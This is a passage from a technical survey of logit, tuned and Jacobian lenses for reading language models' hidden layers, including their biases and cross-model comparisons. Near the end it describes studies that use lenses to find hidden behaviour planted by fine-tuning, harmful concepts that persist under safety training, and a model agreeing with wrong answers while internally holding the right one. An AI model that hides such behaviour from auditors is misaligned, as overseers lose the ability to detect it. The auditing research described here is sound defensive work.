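Experiments that remove layers give further evidence that neighbouring layers use compatible formats. Belrose and colleagues removed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, one at a time. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely raised the perplexity. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy without retraining. If neighbouring layers used very different formats, a layer could hardly have worked with a state that had skipped the previous one. Small changes in format between neighbouring layers can still add up to a large change over dozens of layers.

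From these and other experiments on eight models, Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages. First they combine neighbouring tokens into larger units, then they build features of the task and of the things mentioned. About halfway through, the hidden states begin to align more closely with the vocabulary. The last layer sharpens the prediction by removing features that are no longer needed. If this is right, logit lens readings should improve around the middle of a model even for a word whose information was already present in earlier layers. A sudden rise in a word's probability at that depth is therefore weak evidence that the model has only just computed it.

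### When the top choice stops changing

Belrose and colleagues also measured each prompt's prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top choice no longer changes, regardless of its probability. To test whether harder prompts have a greater depth, they needed an independent measure of difficulty, and used the training step after which the model's own top choice for a prompt stayed the same. Pythia 12B suits this purpose because EleutherAI published 143 versions of it, evenly spaced over training.

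They computed the rank correlation between prediction depth and this training step for eleven multiple-choice tasks. Five of them show the range:

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.395 | 0.435 |
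| RTE (a similar task) | 0.156 | 0.347 |

With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive for all eleven tasks, and it was higher than with the logit lens for eight of them. For QQP and QNLI, the choice of lens alone changed the sign of the correlation, since the model and the prompts were the same. Prompts that the model learned late tended to settle in earlier layers when measured with the logit lens, but in later layers when measured with the tuned lens.

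This correlation is better evidence for the tuned lens than its perplexity is, because the lens's training did not involve earlier versions of the model. Part of the correlation could still come from default answers. If the half-trained model and the translator's constant are both biased towards "yes", then prompts whose final answer is "yes" will seem both easy to learn and quick to settle. A settled answer may also be wrong. On QNLI, the finished model answered only 53 per cent of the questions correctly, little better than chance.

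Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, measured a related quantity with the plain logit lens. The model had to answer a question using several documents, only one of which was relevant. Kongmanee counted the layers between the one where the correct token first reached the top rank and the one from which it stayed there. On average, this gap was largest when the relevant document was in the middle of the input and smaller when it was near the beginning or end. Kongmanee concluded that the model needs more refinement when the information is in the middle. Drift could distort the size of the gap, but it does not easily explain the difference between positions, since all the prompts went through the same layers and the same lens.

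Comparing prompts at one layer is generally safer than comparing layers, because a constant error affects all the prompts in much the same way. That may be why the choice of lens appeared to make little difference in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open language models can be used to explain closed ones. The paper repeated a layer-by-layer analysis on 100 prompts with yes-or-no questions, using tuned lenses instead of the logit lens. It calls this check exploratory, and the check used a single training run and only some of the layers.

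### Do early layers guess frequent words?

In 2020, nostalgebraist described GPT-2 as moving from rough guesses to better ones. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, measured this with the tuned lens. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points, gave the beginnings to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, and recorded the top token at each layer. They also sorted the vocabulary by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia, where the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

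At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, these ten tokens ranked first in more than 75 per cent of the readings, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80 per cent of these early top choices had changed by the final layer. When a token outside the thousand most frequent ranked first at layer 1, it was almost always replaced. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers produce statistical guesses because the model has not yet incorporated enough context, and that later layers refine these guesses.

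With the logit lens, by contrast, frequent tokens are a minority of the top choices in early layers, and tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominate. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's poor decoding of early layers. They add that the rarest group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so it would probably dominate anyway.

But the frequent words could also come from the tuned lens itself. Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for this. In the first, they averaged the probability that the tuned lens gives each token at each layer, and found that the averages matched those of the final layer. They take this to show that the lens does not put too much probability on frequent tokens. The check cannot settle the matter, because a lens that ignores the text would pass it too. For a lens that returns the same distribution q for every text, the training loss splits into two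 parts:

average of KL( final distribution ‖ q ) = KL( average final distribution ‖ q ) + a term that does not depend on q

The loss is therefore smallest when q equals the average final distribution. The lens in the five-word example outputs this average, and it ranks "the" first on every text.

The second check is more convincing. KL divergence gives frequent tokens more influence on training, so Gupta and colleagues trained a new tuned lens with "the" at a thousandth of its usual weight, on a par with tokens ranked between 101 and 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top choice in the early layers, so it is unlikely to have come first with the original lens merely because training had adjusted that lens so often for this one token. However, the other frequent tokens kept their full weight in training. If their output weights have something in common with those of "the", a constant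 that raises "of" and "and" would also raise "the".

Gupta and colleagues also argue that any effect of the loss should appear at every layer, because every translator is trained with the same loss, whereas frequent tokens dominate only in early layers. But the loss should push a translator towards averages only where the state contains little else that helps, so we would expect this to happen less in later layers even with the same loss.

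Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's advantage in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes almost entirely from its constant. If the same is true of Pythia, removing the constant would also remove most of the frequent words, since they are scarce in early logit lens readings. The information that "the" is a common word would then come from the translator, not from the hidden state.

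The two results are compatible as measurements, because the constant raises frequent words, which therefore appear with the tuned lens and not with the logit lens. But they cast doubt on the claim by Gupta and colleagues that the frequent words reflect information in the early states. If the constant explains these words, a reading of "the" at layer 1 is the best guess available to someone who knows the model's average output and almost nothing about this text, rather than a guess made by the model.

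This should not be taken too far, because the result about the constant comes from one model and the frequent-word results come from four others. The early readings in Pythia also seem to depend partly on the text. The top choice varied in its early layers, where "the" was only the second most common, and about a fifth of the early choices among the ten most frequent tokens were still the top choice at the output. Even with an idle matrix, the state is part of the sum and can decide which of several favoured words comes first. A direct test, which neither of the two checks performs, would be to remove the constant from the tuned lenses for Pythia and Llama, or to give them states from unrelated texts, and count the frequent words again.

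The same doubt applies to another finding. Gupta and colleagues grouped the models' final predictions by part of speech and recorded the first layer at which the predicted word ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this layer was on average around 5 for determiners such as "the" and closer to 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They infer that easier words need fewer layers. But a lens that favours "the" in every text will also favour it early in the texts where "the" is the final prediction. Their supporting test, which compared early top choices with the final ones, used the same lens and has the same weakness.

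*Agentic Large Language Models* says the tuned lens reveals that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. A lower KL divergence in early layers does not establish this, because a constant can lower it even if those layers hold no factual information. The evidence would have to show that early readings favour the right fact over equally common wrong ones.

### Where the three lenses agree in Claude Sonnet 4.5

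Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens at 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they renumbered from 0 to 100. They compared the readings on ordinary text by a symmetric version of KL divergence and by how often two lenses gave the same top token. Each lens also assigns every token a vector, the direction in the hidden state that raises that token's score. They compared these vectors between lenses by their cosine, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

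| Layers | Token vectors | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Logit and tuned lens nearly aligned (cosine about 0.9), Jacobian lens almost at right angles to both | No two lenses agree |
| about 38–58 | Jacobian lens turns towards the logit lens (cosine rises from near 0 to about 0.7) | Jacobian and logit lens still far apart |
| about 62–92 | Alignment continues | Jacobian and logit lens converge, tuned lens stays apart |
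| Last few | All nearly aligned | All three agree on the next token |

In the first row, the logit lens and the tuned lens have almost the same vectors but different readings, because the vectors leave out the tuned lens's constant. Similar vectors therefore don't guarantee similar readings. The second row also shows this for the other pair, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.7 but still differ enough to change the top token most of the time. According to Gurnee and colleagues, these are the layers where the Jacobian lens most often picks up concepts that the logit lens misses.

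Between layers 62 and 92, the tuned lens still shows the eventual output, while the logit lens and the Jacobian lens show intermediate steps. In these layers the logit lens does much of what the Jacobian lens does without extra computation, and Gurnee and colleagues say they find it quite useful in practice. In the last few layers, the choice of lens no longer matters. Barez and colleagues call the Jacobian lens uninformative there because it shows little beyond the model's output.

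Gurnee and colleagues also compared the Jacobian lens's vectors between layers and found three blocks, covering roughly the first third of the layers, a long middle part and a short final part. They caution that the change is more gradual in some models and that using only some of the layers makes the blocks look sharper than they are. Belrose and colleagues had found a smooth drift, but they studied a different model, Pythia 12B, and measured the covariance of hidden states rather than lens vectors.

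Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the lack of clear readings in the first third of the layers. The early states may contain nothing that could be put into words, or the lens may fail to find it. One experiment bears on this without using a lens. In 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the input vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors, and gradually shifted the mixture from one country to the other. They did this for 16 pairs of countries. In the early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38 on, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So the model's processing does change at the depth where the readings become clear. But the early states also contain information about the countries, so a noisy reading there does not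 show that the state is empty.

When Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses against the model's own next-token prediction, the tuned lens came first at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens came last, with a higher KL divergence than the plain logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because the lens has a different aim, but noise would also disagree with the output, so disagreement is not evidence that the lens works. That evidence has to come from prompts where the intermediate concept is known.

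### A replication attempt on GPT-2

An amateur replication on GPT-2, published on a forum, also found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. Its author tested GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The first measure was the rank of the model's own top prediction in each layer's reading, over 60 prompts not used to fit the lens. On the small model, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands in the early layers, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 at every layer. On the medium model, the author counts the Jacobian lens as worse at 22 of 23 layers. At the remaining layer the difference is negligible, and the logit lens is still slightly better by the printed ranks, at 220 against 221.

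This measure tests agreement with the next token, which has little bearing on the purpose of the Jacobian lens. The original paper also found that the lens came last in next-token agreement in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The second measure scored the readings against the tokens one to five places further on. This is closer to the stated aim, because the Jacobian lens averages over effects on later positions too. The Jacobian lens again did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats on the small model. If these are differences in log-probability, as the unit suggests, the logit lens gave the later tokens roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times as much probability. On the medium model, the gap was 5.0 nats at the first place and 7.3 at the fifth. It was smaller than on the small model at every distance, and only the difference between near and distant tokens grew, although the author describes the gap as widening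 with scale.

Even the second measure is indirect. The Jacobian lens should reveal concepts that the model is ready to talk about, which may not be among the next five tokens, as in the spider example in the previous section. The post does not test prompts with a known unspoken concept, so it doesn't show that the lens fails at its main task on GPT-2.

The author acknowledges that the work covers only two small models of one family, on which the logit lens works unusually well. The author is also a beginner and had an AI system help write all the code. But in a check of the implementation, its derivatives matched the measured effects of small changes to within about one part in a million. The first lens used only 30 sequences, compared with 1,000 in the original paper, but refitting it on 150 changed almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues also found that ten texts were enough for the lens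 to outperform the others in their tests, so a lack of data is probably not the main problem.

The choice of token positions to average over made much more difference. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408, which was still far worse than the logit lens. These improvements suggest that a few early positions distort the average Jacobian in GPT-2 and account for part of its poor score. However, Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they left out the first positions for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

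The post's most useful lesson is that a lens can achieve good ranks by favouring frequent tokens. The constant in GPT-2's final normalisation favours such tokens. The author found a correlation of 0.656 between the amount it adds to a token's logit and the logarithm of the token's frequency. This improves both lenses' ranks because the model's top predictions are often common words. After the author subtracted the constant, the median rank at the lowest layer went from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. Much of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer therefore did not depend on the text. The Jacobian lens's new rank is worse than chance, since a random ordering of the 50,257 tokens would give a median of about 25,000.

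In a more extreme case, the author kept only the largest 1 per cent of the numbers in the Jacobian lens's matrix, and the lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever ranked first across all 60 prompts, and they were fillers such as commas and spaces. The remaining numbers belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier entries. The lens had won by producing nearly the same output for every prompt, which was visible only in the tokens themselves.

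### What agreement with the output shows about a layer

The two GPT-2 cases and the dispute about frequent words both suggest comparing the lens with the best reading that ignores the text, which is the model's average output, before treating agreement as information about a layer. If the lens does clearly better than this baseline on texts with different answers, the state contains information that predicts the output. With the logit lens, this also shows that the output head can already use that information, whereas a tuned lens's translator may have partly converted it into a usable form.

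Poor agreement is harder to interpret, because the lens may miss information that the state contains. Kongmanee also points out that many layers may do something other than move towards the next token, such as weigh up context.

A measurement by Belrose and colleagues supports this, although they used it to argue that models refine their predictions step by step. In Pythia 6.9B, they compared each layer's update with the direction in which the prediction error would rise fastest. At every layer, the update pointed at least slightly away from that direction at least 95 per cent of the time, far more often than expected by chance, so the updates tend to improve the prediction. But the cosine between the two never exceeded 0.05 in size, so at most 0.25 per cent of an update's squared length lay along the direction that reduces the error fastest. A layer can therefore do a great deal that barely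 affects its agreement with the output, including work that improves the prediction only after later layers use it.

Measuring agreement also makes the final output the standard, even when readings from earlier layers are more accurate. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which the prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens readings were most accurate at an early layer and no better than guessing by the final one. Scoring layers by agreement with the output would make the most accurate layer look like a stage before the model had settled on its answer.

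## Comparing models: families, fine-tuned versions and other architectures

A lens reading depends on the model's tokenizer, vocabulary and output head, which are the same for every layer of one model but may all differ between models. If "France" ranks first at layer 12 of one model and 400th at layer 12 of another, the second model may contain less information about France at that layer, or it may contain the same information in a form that its output head decodes poorly.

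### Where the logit lens failed

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but yields little from GPT-Neo, as described in the first section. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues reported that it also worked poorly on BigScience's BLOOM and on OPT-125M, the smallest of Meta's OPT models. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top token was often the input token already at that position rather than a plausible next token.

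All these models predict text normally at their output, and the tuned lens gets much better predictions from the same hidden states. So the logit lens fails mostly because of a mismatch between the middle layers and the output head. Someone comparing GPT-2 with BLOOM using only the logit lens could easily have concluded that BLOOM starts predicting much later.

Even the tuned lens results from that paper are hard to compare between families, because the procedure varied. Belrose and colleagues kept the last layer for GPT-Neo but left it out for GPT-2, Pythia and OPT. They trained the lenses for GPT-2 and BLOOM on text from the Pile, a large public collection, because those models' validation data was not available. The best comparison is within the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which share an architecture, training data and code. Perplexities at a given depth varied less among these models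 with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, so some of the differences the logit lens showed probably came from the lens itself.

### What differs between two models

Several ordinary design choices change a reading without changing what the model has worked out:

| Difference | Example | Effect on a lens reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | One model has a single token for a name, another splits it into four | The lens can only rank pieces of the name in the second model |
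| Vocabulary size | About 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia, over 250,000 in BLOOM | The same rank or logit has a different meaning |
| Normalisation | GPT-2 adds a learned constant, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 do not | The constant favours certain tokens, and in GPT-2 these are frequent ones |
| Place of the normalisation | Before each layer or after it | The final state is a plain sum of updates only in the first case |
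| Embeddings | One matrix for input and output, or two | With one matrix, early readings tend to repeat the input |
| Depth | 24 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 64 in Qwen3.6-27B | Layer 12 is halfway through one model and near the start of the other |
| Outlier entries | Two appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B | They change the size of the whole state and with it the probabilities |

Vocabulary size can have a large effect on a token's probability. If a token's logit is 12 higher than that of every other token, and all the others are equal, its probability is 76 per cent with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 39 per cent with one of 250,000. Ranks are also hard to compare, since the top 100 tokens are 0.2 per cent of the smaller vocabulary and 0.04 per cent of the larger.

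Perplexity depends on the tokenizer because it is an average per token. Suppose two models each give a 12-byte text a probability of 1/64, which is 6 bits. If one model splits the text into two tokens, its perplexity is 8. If the other splits it into three, its perplexity is 4, although both predicted the text equally well. Dividing the bits by the number of bytes gives 0.5 bits per byte for both, so bits per byte is better for comparing models with different tokenizers.

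### Recurrent models

A recurrent model lacks the usual kind of attention. It processes text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens in memory. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested the lenses on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. The lenses can be applied directly because their algebra doesn't use attention itself, and the layers of both designs, like a transformer's, normalise a copy of the state before adding an update to the residual stream.

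Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba, from 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for a 3-billion-parameter version of RWKV. All four models were trained on the Pile. To compare these models with a transformer of similar size, they plotted perplexity against relative depth (the layer number divided by the total number of layers). The tuned lens had a much lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers.

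With the logit lens, Mamba and RWKV had similar perplexities in later layers, but Mamba's was much higher in early ones. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of one embedding matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into scores. The other models in the comparison use two. At the input, the state is the current token's vector, so with a shared matrix each token's score is the dot product of its vector with the current token's normalised vector. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (2, 0), (1.4, 1.4) and (0, 2). If the input is the second token, the normalised state is (1, 1) and the scores are 2, 2.8 and 2, so the input token scores highest. This happens whenever the vectors have about the same length. Since the next token is rarely the same as the current one, perplexity is very high.

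Mamba's poor early score therefore comes from its output head and doesn't show that Mamba predicts worse than RWKV in its early layers. BLOOM and OPT-125M also use one matrix for both input and output embeddings, which may be why their readings repeat the input. But GPT-2 does too, and its readings stop resembling the input after the first layer. The readings must also depend on how quickly the early layers move the state away from the input token's vector.

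Plotting the curves against relative depth lines up their beginnings and ends, but the middles may not correspond. Layers also differ between designs, since each has two parts in a transformer or RWKV but is a single block in Mamba. If one curve bends at 60 per cent of the depth and another at 70 per cent, that is weak evidence that the models do the same work at different depths.

### Measuring agreement between models

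Lenses need access to a model's internals, which the companies behind GPT and Gemini do not give. *Surrogate Fidelity* therefore studies when researchers can use open models to explain closed ones. It compares eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 short passages, each with a yes-or-no question.

The comparison uses the log-odds of the two possible answers:

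log-odds = log P("true") − log P("false")

For single tokens, this equals the logit difference. To allow for different tokenizers, the paper sums the probabilities of nine written forms of each answer, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE" with and without a leading space.

It then computes two measures for each pair of models:

prediction fidelity = r² between the two models' log-odds, over all prompts

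attribution fidelity = r² between the two models' changes in log-odds, over all removed sentences

Here r² is the square of the ordinary correlation. For attribution fidelity, a program deletes one sentence of the prompt at a time and records how much the log-odds change. Two models with high prediction fidelity give similar answers with similar relative confidence. High attribution fidelity means that the same sentences influence both models' answers.

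A correlation ignores differences of scale. If one model's log-odds on three prompts are 1, 2 and 4 and another's are 10, 20 and 40, then r² is 1. This is useful because log-odds exceed 30 in magnitude for GPT-4.1 but stay below 10 for Llama-8B. But squaring the correlation also discards its sign, so a model that always gave the opposite answer, with log-odds of -1, -2 and -4, would have perfect fidelity too.

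Over all pairs, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Attribution fidelity was 0.175 when the attributions were shuffled and at least 0.913 between repeated measurements of the same thing. Agreement between models on which sentences matter is therefore well above chance but well below the method's limit, so models can agree on an answer for different reasons.

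But the gap between the two medians comes partly from pooling "true" and "false" prompts. If two models both give high log-odds to prompts whose answer is "true" and low log-odds to the rest, the correlation will be high even if their confidence is unrelated within each group. Among prompts whose correct answer was "true", median prediction fidelity fell to 0.498 and attribution fidelity stayed at 0.428. Among "false" prompts, they were 0.407 and 0.429. On prompts that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity was more than twice as high as prediction fidelity. A high pooled correlation between two models' readings may therefore show little more than that both models answer correctly.

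Success in explaining closed models depends on the prompt. The paper used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In a third of the prompts, one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer. For these, the prediction was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent by chance and 63 per cent for choosing the sentence with the most words in common. For the other prompts, it was right 47 per cent of the time.

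### Agreement by layer

*Surrogate Fidelity* also uses the logit lens to compute both measures at every layer of five open models (Llama-3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5). It uses 500 BoolQ prompts and compares layers across models by expressing each layer's position as a fraction of its model's depth. Attribution fidelity stays below about 0.08 for the first 55 per cent of the depth, rises sharply between 55 and 70 per cent, and reaches about 0.40 at the output. Prediction fidelity also starts low and rises about halfway through.

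A third measurement makes it doubtful that the models work differently at first and then converge. The paper also recorded how far the hidden state moves, in any direction, when a sentence is removed from the prompt. On this measure the models' results correlate well almost from the start, with an r² of about 0.65 to 0.85 over most of the depth. So even in early layers, the same sentences tend to change the state a lot in each model. The models differ there in how much of that change lies along the direction from "false" to "true" in the output head, which is all that the lens picks up. If hidden states only begin to align with the vocabulary about halfway through, as Lad and colleagues propose, agreement under the logit lens would rise there even if the models had shared the underlying information earlier.

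If format alone explained the low early agreement, tuned lenses should have raised it, but they made little difference in the exploratory check described in the previous section. They had been trained on other BoolQ prompts, which should have made it easy for them to pick up early signs of the answer. This result counts somewhat against the format explanation, although the amount of training also differed between models.

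The paper used two controls to test whether the late rise depends on the question. When it replaced "true" and "false" with random word pairs such as "fun" and "new", agreement fell with depth. When it used random directions in the hidden state, agreement rose to between 0.13 and 0.15 in the late layers and ended at 0.11. About a quarter of the final 0.40 therefore reflects some general similarity between late layers rather than the answer.

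Four of the five models are Qwen models, so six of the ten pairs behind the average curve compare one size of Qwen with another. The other four pairs compare a Qwen model with the one model from another family. The curve is therefore better evidence of how Qwen models of different sizes resemble each other than of how language models in general do.

The result also depends on which quantity is compared. The true-or-false contrast begins to agree between models at around half their depth, but the full distribution over the vocabulary comes within 0.1 nats of the final one only in the last one to three layers of each model. At the input, the log-odds depend only on the token that opens the model's turn in its chat format. This token is the same for every prompt but differs between model families, so a difference between families at the input reflects their chat formats and tokenizers.

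### One lens for a model and its descendants

Many models are made by fine-tuning, which is training an existing model further on new data. The original and the fine-tuned version usually have the same tokenizer, depth and architecture, so most of the differences in the table above don't apply. But the format of the hidden states may still change, and a lens made for the original could then give wrong readings on the fine-tuned version.

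Belrose and colleagues tested whether a tuned lens still works after fine-tuning, using Meta's LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They combined the translators trained on LLaMA with Vicuna's unembedding matrix and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. On general text, the copied lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final predictions than the lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. They conclude that fine-tuning hardly affects the representations that the tuned lens uses.

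The worst case, 0.3 bits per byte, is not small. English text has roughly four bytes per token, so this is more than 1 bit per token. The test also measures agreement with the output, averaged over a lot of text, so a copied lens could pass it and still fail to show an intermediate concept that never reaches the output.

Later evidence suggests that this can happen. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used the Jacobian lens on questions such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Nobody names the country, and scripted speakers first give a wrong answer, which the model often went along with. Ni and Zou measured how often the right country was among the top 100 tokens of the reading, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated country. For the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-4-E4B, the difference was 0.105 with a lens fitted on the base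 model and 0.237 with a lens fitted on the tuned model. The 95 per cent intervals, 0.065 to 0.150 and 0.175 to 0.299, do not overlap.

The gap between the two Gemma lenses is more likely to come from the difference between the base and tuned models than from the texts used to fit the lenses. The fitting texts might explain part of it, since the lenses came from different sources. But when Ni and Zou refitted the lens for Qwen3.5-4B on several kinds of text, the readings changed by about 0.02 or less, and a refit for Llama changed the result only from 0.034 to 0.024. With both Gemma lenses, the reading for the right country was above the control, so a base-model lens can detect a concept and still give an amount that is wrong by half.

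Other studies use the base model's lens on purpose. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) looks for hidden behaviour that someone may have added to a public model by fine-tuning. It uses the base model's lens and output head for every fine-tuned version because an auditor always has the base model, the compute-intensive fitting has to happen only once, and the base model's head cannot introduce any new signal of its own. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) likewise applies a Jacobian lens fitted on the base model to dozens of fine-tuned versions.

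A shared matrix J also has a mathematical advantage, because one can subtract the hidden states before reading them:

J h_tuned − J h_base = J ( h_tuned − h_base )

Both studies use this to read the average difference between the two models' states on the same text. If each model had a separate matrix, there would be no single difference vector to read. Petrowitsch and colleagues rescale each difference to a standard length, and the normalisation would remove its length anyway. A tiny change therefore gives just as clear a list of words as a large one, so the list shows the direction of the change but not its size.

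### A shared map or one for each model

If each model has its own matrix, the difference between the states just before the output head splits into two parts:

J_B h_B − J_A h_A = J_A ( h_B − h_A ) + ( J_B − J_A ) h_B

The first part comes from the change in the hidden states, read with A's matrix. The second comes from the change in the later layers, which J_B summarises. Using the same matrix for both models keeps only the first part.

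A small example shows how far apart the results can be. In model A, the state is (2, 0) and the map scores the word "France" by the first entry, which gives 2 (the normalisation is left out). Fine-tuning could change the model in either of two ways:

| What fine-tuning did | State in B | B's own map | Change with separate maps | Change with A's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved "France" to the second entry, in the state and in the later layers | (0, 2) | second entry | 0 | −2 |
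| Left the state alone but halved the later layers' response | (2, 0) | half the first entry | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, the shared map shows a drop even though B is as disposed to output "France" as A was. In the second, it shows no change even though B is less disposed to output it. Separate maps are therefore better for comparing what two models are disposed to output, and a shared map is better for finding out whether the states themselves have changed.

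Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DangerLens*, give all the numbers needed to see the effect in real models. They made two versions of Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes. One received only safety training. The other first learned from 1,000 harmful examples and then received the same safety training. Afterwards both versions refused almost all harmful requests. Yang and colleagues took the top 20 tokens of the reading at four points in each answer, and a language model judged which of these tokens named a harmful aim or method relevant to the request. The table gives the average count for the version with harmful training minus the count for the other:

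| Lens | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| Jacobian lens fitted on each version | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| One Jacobian lens fitted on the original model | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |

For the 4B model, the measured difference is about one extra harmful word in every eight lists with lenses fitted on each version, and one in every three with the shared lens. The hidden states and answers were the same in all three rows, so the choice of lens alone changed the difference by a factor of 2.5, or nearly 6 with the logit lens included. The logit lens gave the smallest difference even though it also uses one map, the identity matrix, for both versions, so sharing a map does not by itself make the difference large.

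It is uncertain why the shared Jacobian lens finds more. Safety training may have taught the later layers to suppress harmful words. If so, a map from the original model would leave out that suppression and show more harmful words in both versions, and the difference could grow simply because both counts grew. Alternatively, the later layers may have changed differently in the two versions, in a way that partly hides a real difference between their states. Separate counts for each version would help distinguish these explanations. The comparison of lenses also uses only one training run at each size.

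The sign of the difference is more reliable than its size. Both Jacobian versions show more harmful words after harmful training at all three model sizes, and Yang and colleagues got similar results when they refitted the 4B lenses on three other sets of text. A claim that the second version's difference is "two and a half times" that of someone else's model would be meaningless unless both studies used the same kind of map.

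### What a sound comparison holds fixed

The text should be the same for both models, including any text they produce. Yang and colleagues took their readings while each version was writing its own answer, at the first word and at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the answer's length. If one version refuses with "I can't help with phishing" and the other with "I can't help with that", the readings may differ because of the word "phishing". Giving both versions the same prewritten refusal would remove this possibility. For models with different tokenizers, the readings should come from positions where both have just read the same characters.

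The layers and the scoring rule matter just as much. Ni and Zou tested four models and fixed their choices for each one before the test, but the choices differed between models. For Qwen3.6-27B they read layers 52 to 55 of 64 and got 0.22. Layer 62, which their earlier rule would have selected, gives 0.73. The scoring rule can even change which model comes out ahead:

| Model | Top 100, above control | Top 500, above control | Rank advantage over control, in powers of ten |
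|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Qwen3.6-27B clearly retains the unspoken country and Llama barely does when retention is measured by the top 100 tokens, but Llama is slightly ahead when it is measured by the rank advantage. The vocabularies range from 128,256 to 262,144 tokens, so the top-100 criterion is about twice as strict for some models as for others. Llama's prompts were also in a chat format, while the other models' prompts were plain transcripts.

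Comparisons between models also need to account for differences in behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues studied whether the way a model acquires a habit affects how easily lenses and other tools reveal it. A model that shows the habit more often would probably be easier to read for that reason alone, so they adjusted the training until nearly all versions of the same base model showed the habit at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference version. Behaviour can also differ between base models and their chat versions. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, the instruction-tuned Qwen models separate "true" from "false" prompts more strongly as they get larger, but the log-odds of the base models stay near zero at every size. If a lens shows a weaker preference for "true" in a base model, the reason may be that the model has not learned to answer in that format.

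When these conditions cannot all be met, comparing changes within each model is safer than comparing the readings themselves. For example, a researcher can measure how a word's rank changes in each model when the prompt makes the word relevant, and check whether the change has the same sign in both. This removes any constant bias the lens has towards the word, but the sizes of the two changes still cannot be compared directly, because the models may differ in scale and in how well the lens fits them. Ni and Zou similarly test each model's readings against a control within that model, and report the pattern across models only as an observation.

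## Tests in which the intermediate step is known

To test whether a lens finds the steps that lead to a prediction, researchers can use questions that a model can hardly answer without first working out a particular concept. This is more direct than checking agreement with the final prediction, which does not show whether the lens finds those steps. The researchers know the concept in advance, and it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a lens that ranks it highly is doing more than repeating the input or predicting the output.

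### From a two-step question to a score

One prompt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", which normally requires working out that the animal is a spider and then recalling that spiders have eight legs. To test a lens for the intermediate concept, "spider", a researcher picks a token position, computes the lens reading there at every layer and looks up the word's rank in each reading. With the Jacobian lens, "spider" appears at intermediate layers.

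In the Gemma example from *J-Space*, where the prompt ends in "spins webs has", the spider appeared in both lenses' readings, but several layers earlier with the Jacobian lens. By layer 25, the Jacobian lens's readings had changed to "legs" and "claws", while "eight" appeared in the logit lens's readings at layer 29.

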